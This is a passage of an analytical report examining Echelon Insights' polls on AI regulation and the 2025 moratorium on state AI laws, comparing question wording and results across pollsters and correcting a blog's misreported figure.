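- The introduction describes payment as "forcing" companies to pay.
- The answer in favor of payment says owners should "always" be paid, which excludes anyone who would make exceptions. The opposing answer covers only content that is already free to read.

The last point means that a voter who wants newspapers to be paid for paywalled articles, but not for free ones, would have to choose free use or "unsure". The 14-point lead for free use is too large to be sampling error, but the wording could easily have caused it. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample the question without the introduction.

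A question about Hollywood, asked during the 2023 writers' and actors' strike, slightly strengthens this suspicion. This time Echelon put the case for AI first and ended with the critics' warning that studios could replace actors without paying them fairly. Fifty-two percent of voters expected AI's impact to be mostly negative, and 25 percent expected it to be mostly positive. In both questions, more voters agreed with the argument they read last. Two examples don't prove that order was the cause, and voters may have sympathized with actors more than with websites.

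Echelon asked voters two questions about digitally recreating actors without giving arguments for or against. Voters opposed recreating dead actors by 53 percent to 25, a slightly wider margin than the one against making living actors look younger. Women were much more opposed than men to both practices, and 60 percent of women opposed recreating dead actors. But Echelon asked whether movies *should* do these things, so the results don't show whether voters want the government to ban them.

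### What happens when other pollsters ask?

Other pollsters also find majorities for regulation, but their size depends heavily on the alternative offered in the question. In August 2025, the month of Echelon's 59-to-27 result, 71 percent of adult citizens told YouGov that the AI industry should be more regulated, and 7 percent said it should be less regulated. YouGov's question included no argument for either side. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found majorities for regulation to protect public safety (68 percent) and economic stability (61 percent), according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

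The most lopsided results come from questions that offer a weak alternative to regulation. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reports that 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6 percent preferred no regulation. Very few people want no rules for anything, so this result is weak evidence of how much regulation voters want.

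A May 2026 Fox News poll gave registered voters a more serious choice, between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80 percent put the public interest first, including 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans, while 19 percent put innovation first. Almost nobody was undecided, so some people who would have told Echelon they were unsure must have picked a side.

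In the same poll, 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A month later, only 4 percent of voters in Echelon Insights' June survey named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues. Both results can be right, because respondents can call AI urgent without ranking it against other issues, while naming it as a top issue means leaving out the cost of living or healthcare. The 4 percent figure is probably the better guide to how people will vote, and the 77 percent figure to whether they would object to a new law.

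The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In February and March 2026, 65 percent of adults said "too little," and 68 percent did in June and July, while 8 percent said "too much" both times. The increase could be due to chance. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, which makes small changes easier to detect, but the 3.4-point rise among them was not statistically significant.

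Party differences were much larger in Annenberg's survey than in the Fox poll. In the summer wave, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said "too little", while 12 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said "about right". Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, which in 2026 was a Republican administration's. Some Republicans who want regulation may have been reluctant to say their own side had failed to provide it.

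Age differences also vary with the question. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were 22 points less likely than those 65 and over to put the public interest first. But in Annenberg's summer survey, young adults were at least as likely as older ones to say the government had done too little (74 percent versus 70 percent).

Majorities also support regulation when pollsters mention its possible drawbacks. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority favored stricter regulation even if it meant losing the lead in AI to China. CISSM tested five proposals under consideration in Congress. Respondents found it persuasive that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still backed all five. This is better evidence that support extends to actual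 laws than Echelon's question provides.

The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), a survey from August 2025, describes views on regulation as "polarized" and sharply divided over government intervention. If this means the parties are divided, it is hard to reconcile with the other polls. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found in December 2025 that support for more regulation was similar regardless of party.

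Echelon may find somewhat more support for regulation than a survey of all adults would, because it samples likely voters. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), which used voter files to check who had voted, found that voters favor regulation more than non-voters do.

Support for regulation also doesn't imply trust in the government to do it well. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* found that only 35 percent of the public trusted the federal government to govern AI effectively, compared with 50 percent who trusted tech companies and 56 percent who trusted independent experts.

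## What did the 2025 poll on banning state AI laws find?

In a May 2025 Echelon poll of 1,022 voters, 59 percent opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and 25 percent supported it. Seventy percent said Congress should not prohibit state AI and tech regulation, because doing so could roll back protections for children. That figure and several higher ones from the same poll depend more on question wording than the 59 percent figure does.

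### The state-law moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in their 2025 tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, a McClatchy news report, reproduces the text. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22.

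Supporters argued that a moratorium would keep the rules consistent across the country and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). But the House provision contained no federal rules to replace the state ones, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. A voter could therefore want a single national law and still oppose the moratorium.

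Under the Senate's version, a state that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, allowed the moratorium to stay. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

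By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, though the Trump administration had tried to weaken them by executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading House bill would block some state rules for AI developers, but its sponsors were rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in effect.

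### What Echelon asked

Common Sense Media, which rates media for families and campaigns on children's online safety, was already fighting the moratorium when Echelon ran the poll. Its founder, James Steyer, condemned the moratorium on May 12 in the group's *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025). Echelon interviewed voters from May 20 to 22, and on May 21 Common Sense Media led 77 advocacy groups in urging Congress to drop the moratorium.

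The table gives the main results in percent. They come from the sponsor's release, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), from the McClatchy report, and from Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a list compiled by an advocacy group. The descriptions are paraphrases, and a dash means none of the three sources gives a figure.

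| Subject | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59 oppose, 25 support | 50 oppose, 31 support |
| Effect of the ban on their support for the budget bill | 52 less likely, 15 more likely | – |
| Whom they trust more to regulate AI | 53 state and local leaders, 15 Washington | – |
| Who should regulate AI | 73 both states and the federal government | – |
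| Congress should not prohibit state AI and tech rules, because children could lose protections | 70 | 68 |
| Congress should not take away states' right to make technology laws | 77 agree, 13 disagree | – |
| States should not have to sit out a decade of fast-moving AI | 81 agree, 11 disagree | 78 agree |
| Congress should not ban state laws on children's online safety and privacy | 81 agree, 12 disagree | – |
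| Protecting children online, or avoiding regulation to help growth and innovation | 86 protection, 7 growth | – |
| Children seeing highly sexualized AI content | 93 concerned | 95 concerned |
| Effect of AI chatbots and companions on children | 85 concerned | – |

Common Sense Media's release gives party figures only for Republicans, whose party had written the provision. If Republicans made up 40 percent of the sample, as in other Echelon surveys, about 65 percent of the other respondents opposed the ban.

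Echelon's stated margin of error was 3.4 points, which implies a margin of about 6 points on the 34-point lead for opposition to the ban. Among Republicans, opposition led by 19 points, with a margin of roughly 9 or 10. Both leads are too large to be chance, though half of Republicans either supported the ban or had no opinion.

### How much did the child-safety wording matter?

The statement behind the 70 percent result said that Congress should leave state AI and tech laws alone because children could otherwise lose protections online. Few people want to oppose protecting children, so including that reason made the position easier to accept. It also made disagreement hard to interpret, because someone who rejected the statement might have supported the moratorium, or might have opposed it on other grounds and doubted that it would affect children.

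Fifty percent of Republicans opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, but 68 percent took the states' side when the wording mentioned children. Among all other voters, the share siding with the states rose only from about 65 to 71 percent, again assuming that Republicans were 40 percent of the sample. The wording therefore probably explains much of the two parties' near-agreement on the child-safety question. Loyalty may also have played a part, since Republicans who opposed the ban in the budget bill were objecting to part of their own president's main bill.

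It isn't clear whether respondents heard the case for one national rule before answering. None of the published wording includes it. The closest is the question that set protecting children against "economic growth and innovation", which doesn't raise the problem of fifty conflicting sets of rules. The 70 percent figure could come from a forced-choice question, in which respondents pick the closer of two opposing statements, and the other statement could have made the case for a national rule. An opposing argument might explain why the result is 7 to 11 points lower than the three agree-or-disagree results about states, but Common Sense Media's release gives only the statement that the 70 percent backed.

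If respondents heard the argument for a single national standard, 70 percent is strong evidence that voters preferred to let states pass their own AI laws. Otherwise, the result shows only that most voters accept child safety as a good reason to let states do so. They might have changed their minds after hearing what it would cost small companies to comply with fifty different laws.

The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Common Sense Media's release lists findings on sexualized content and social media before those on the moratorium. If Echelon asked the questions in that order, voters had just been thinking about harmful things children might see online when they were asked about the moratorium. Neither the release nor the news coverage gives the question order.

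The child-safety argument had a factual basis, however. The moratorium would have blocked state laws against AI-generated child pornography and laws requiring AI companions to disclose that they aren't human, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. The poll also has an advantage over Echelon's regular question on whether regulation is necessary, because it covered a specific provision that Congress was considering at the time.

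### Do other polls agree?

The Institute for Family Studies' article reports a June 18, 2025 YouGov poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024. The institute's scholars had criticized the moratorium, so this sponsor wasn't neutral either, but the question was worded neutrally. YouGov asked whether respondents supported or opposed legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", without mentioning children or the budget bill. Fifty-five percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure.

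Opposition led by 37 points in the YouGov poll and by 34 in Echelon's, so the 59 percent figure holds up well under plainer wording. In the YouGov poll, 44 percent of Trump voters and 65 percent of Harris voters opposed the moratorium. A November 2025 follow-up reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that 57 percent opposed blocking state AI laws through the annual defense bill, while 19 percent supported it.

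A poll paid for by TechNet, a technology trade group on the other side of the debate, appeared to find the opposite. In early June 2025, Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters whether they would prefer "a single national development policy" for AI or "50 individual states mandating their own". Seventy-one percent chose the national policy, according to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

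About seven in ten voters sided with the states in one poll, and about the same share preferred a national policy in another less than two weeks later. Many people probably hold both views. TechNet's question offered a national policy, which the moratorium did not. It had no "unsure" option and no option for both national and state rules, which 73 percent of voters wanted in Echelon's poll.

Later in the survey, Morning Consult asked about 1,000 state bills, competition with China and the burden on startups, and gave one sentence to the case for state action. When it then repeated the first question, support for a national policy had risen only from 71 to 76 percent, so the choice of answer options probably did more to produce TechNet's majority than the one-sided arguments did.

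*National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted in November 2025 by Demand Progress, an advocacy group. Asked about a bill to prevent states from passing AI laws, 52 percent said states should be allowed to make their own and 35 percent said they shouldn't. In a later question, 53 percent preferred a federal minimum that states could add to, while 34 percent preferred a single national standard.

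Republicans were less consistent. In the Demand Progress poll, they favored letting states make their own laws by 47% to 41%, then preferred a single national standard by 46% to 38%. When the next question described a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, they favored letting states add rules by 44% to 40%. Each of these leads is close to or within its margin of error. The poll asked about national standards only after several questions that presented the ban on state laws as a Republican policy, which may have made Republicans more likely to support it.

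The 2025 moratorium offered nothing in place of the state laws it blocked. Some Republicans who opposed it might still support a federal override that set national rules.

### How did 59 percent become 81 percent?

*A Dangerous Disconnect*, a blog post about the poll, reports that 81 percent of registered voters opposed the moratorium, but the correct figure is 59 percent. Eighty-one percent is the share who agreed that AI advances are exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Eighty-one percent also agreed that Congress shouldn't ban state laws on children's online safety.

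Agreement with the statement about the sidelines is easy to mistake for opposition to the moratorium, because the statement describes the moratorium in unflattering terms. But 59 percent of voters opposed the moratorium and another 16 percent took no side. Even if all 75 percent agreed with the statement, at least 6 percent of voters must have agreed with it and supported the moratorium. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially statements with several reasonable parts.

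The post's opening paragraph includes the phrase "maintaining a passive tone and targeting approximately 900 words", which looks like a leftover instruction to a chatbot. A chatbot may therefore have made the error, though people misread polls in the same way.

Most of the coverage reported the figures correctly. McClatchy reported 59 percent against and 25 percent in favor, and kept the agree-or-disagree statements separate. Mashable's article, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025), also used the 59 percent figure and identified Common Sense Media as an advocate for safety legislation. Even *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce AI Safety Laws*, later campaign material from Common Sense Media, the poll's sponsor, correctly described the "more than 4 in 5" as people who agreed with a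 statement.

Some accounts were imprecise in other ways. Common Sense Media's release opens by saying that Americans "strongly oppose" the ban, but its 59 percent figure combines strong and somewhat strong opposition without giving separate numbers. In the YouGov poll, 36 percent of voters were strongly opposed. Public Citizen calls Echelon's respondents "likely voters" in one place and "registered voters" in another. It also lists the Echelon poll among its evidence that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", although 81 percent of respondents agreed with a statement calling AI advances exciting.

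In a statement in the release, which both news articles quoted, Kristen Soltis Anderson said that voters worry about the dangers of AI-generated content for children and don't want Washington dictating to the states how to deal with it. The poll supports both claims. But her statement presents the moratorium as a matter of children and AI-generated content, while the provision also covered automated decision systems of every kind, including those that employers and lenders use. And 73 percent wanted both levels of government to regulate AI, so most voters wanted Washington to have a role.

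### Later commissioned polls on AI

Echelon has polled on AI for outside clients at least twice since, both times about families. National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026) reports on one of these surveys, of 1,511 parents of public school students, 56 percent of whom said their child already used AI chatbots. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, released the results in March 2026 while opposing a House bill on children's online safety that it said would weaken stronger state protections. Its headline was that eight in ten parents want Congress to pass "meaningful child protections" and "not a Big Tech giveaway". The second phrase is the group's description of the bill, so the headline is poor evidence of what parents thought of the bill.

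Four days later, Common Sense Media (2026) published a survey of parents and of children aged 12 to 17, which Echelon conducted with Lake Research Partners, a Democratic polling firm. Nearly two in three parents expected AI to change the world as dramatically as electricity and the internet did, and the children were generally more optimistic than the parents.
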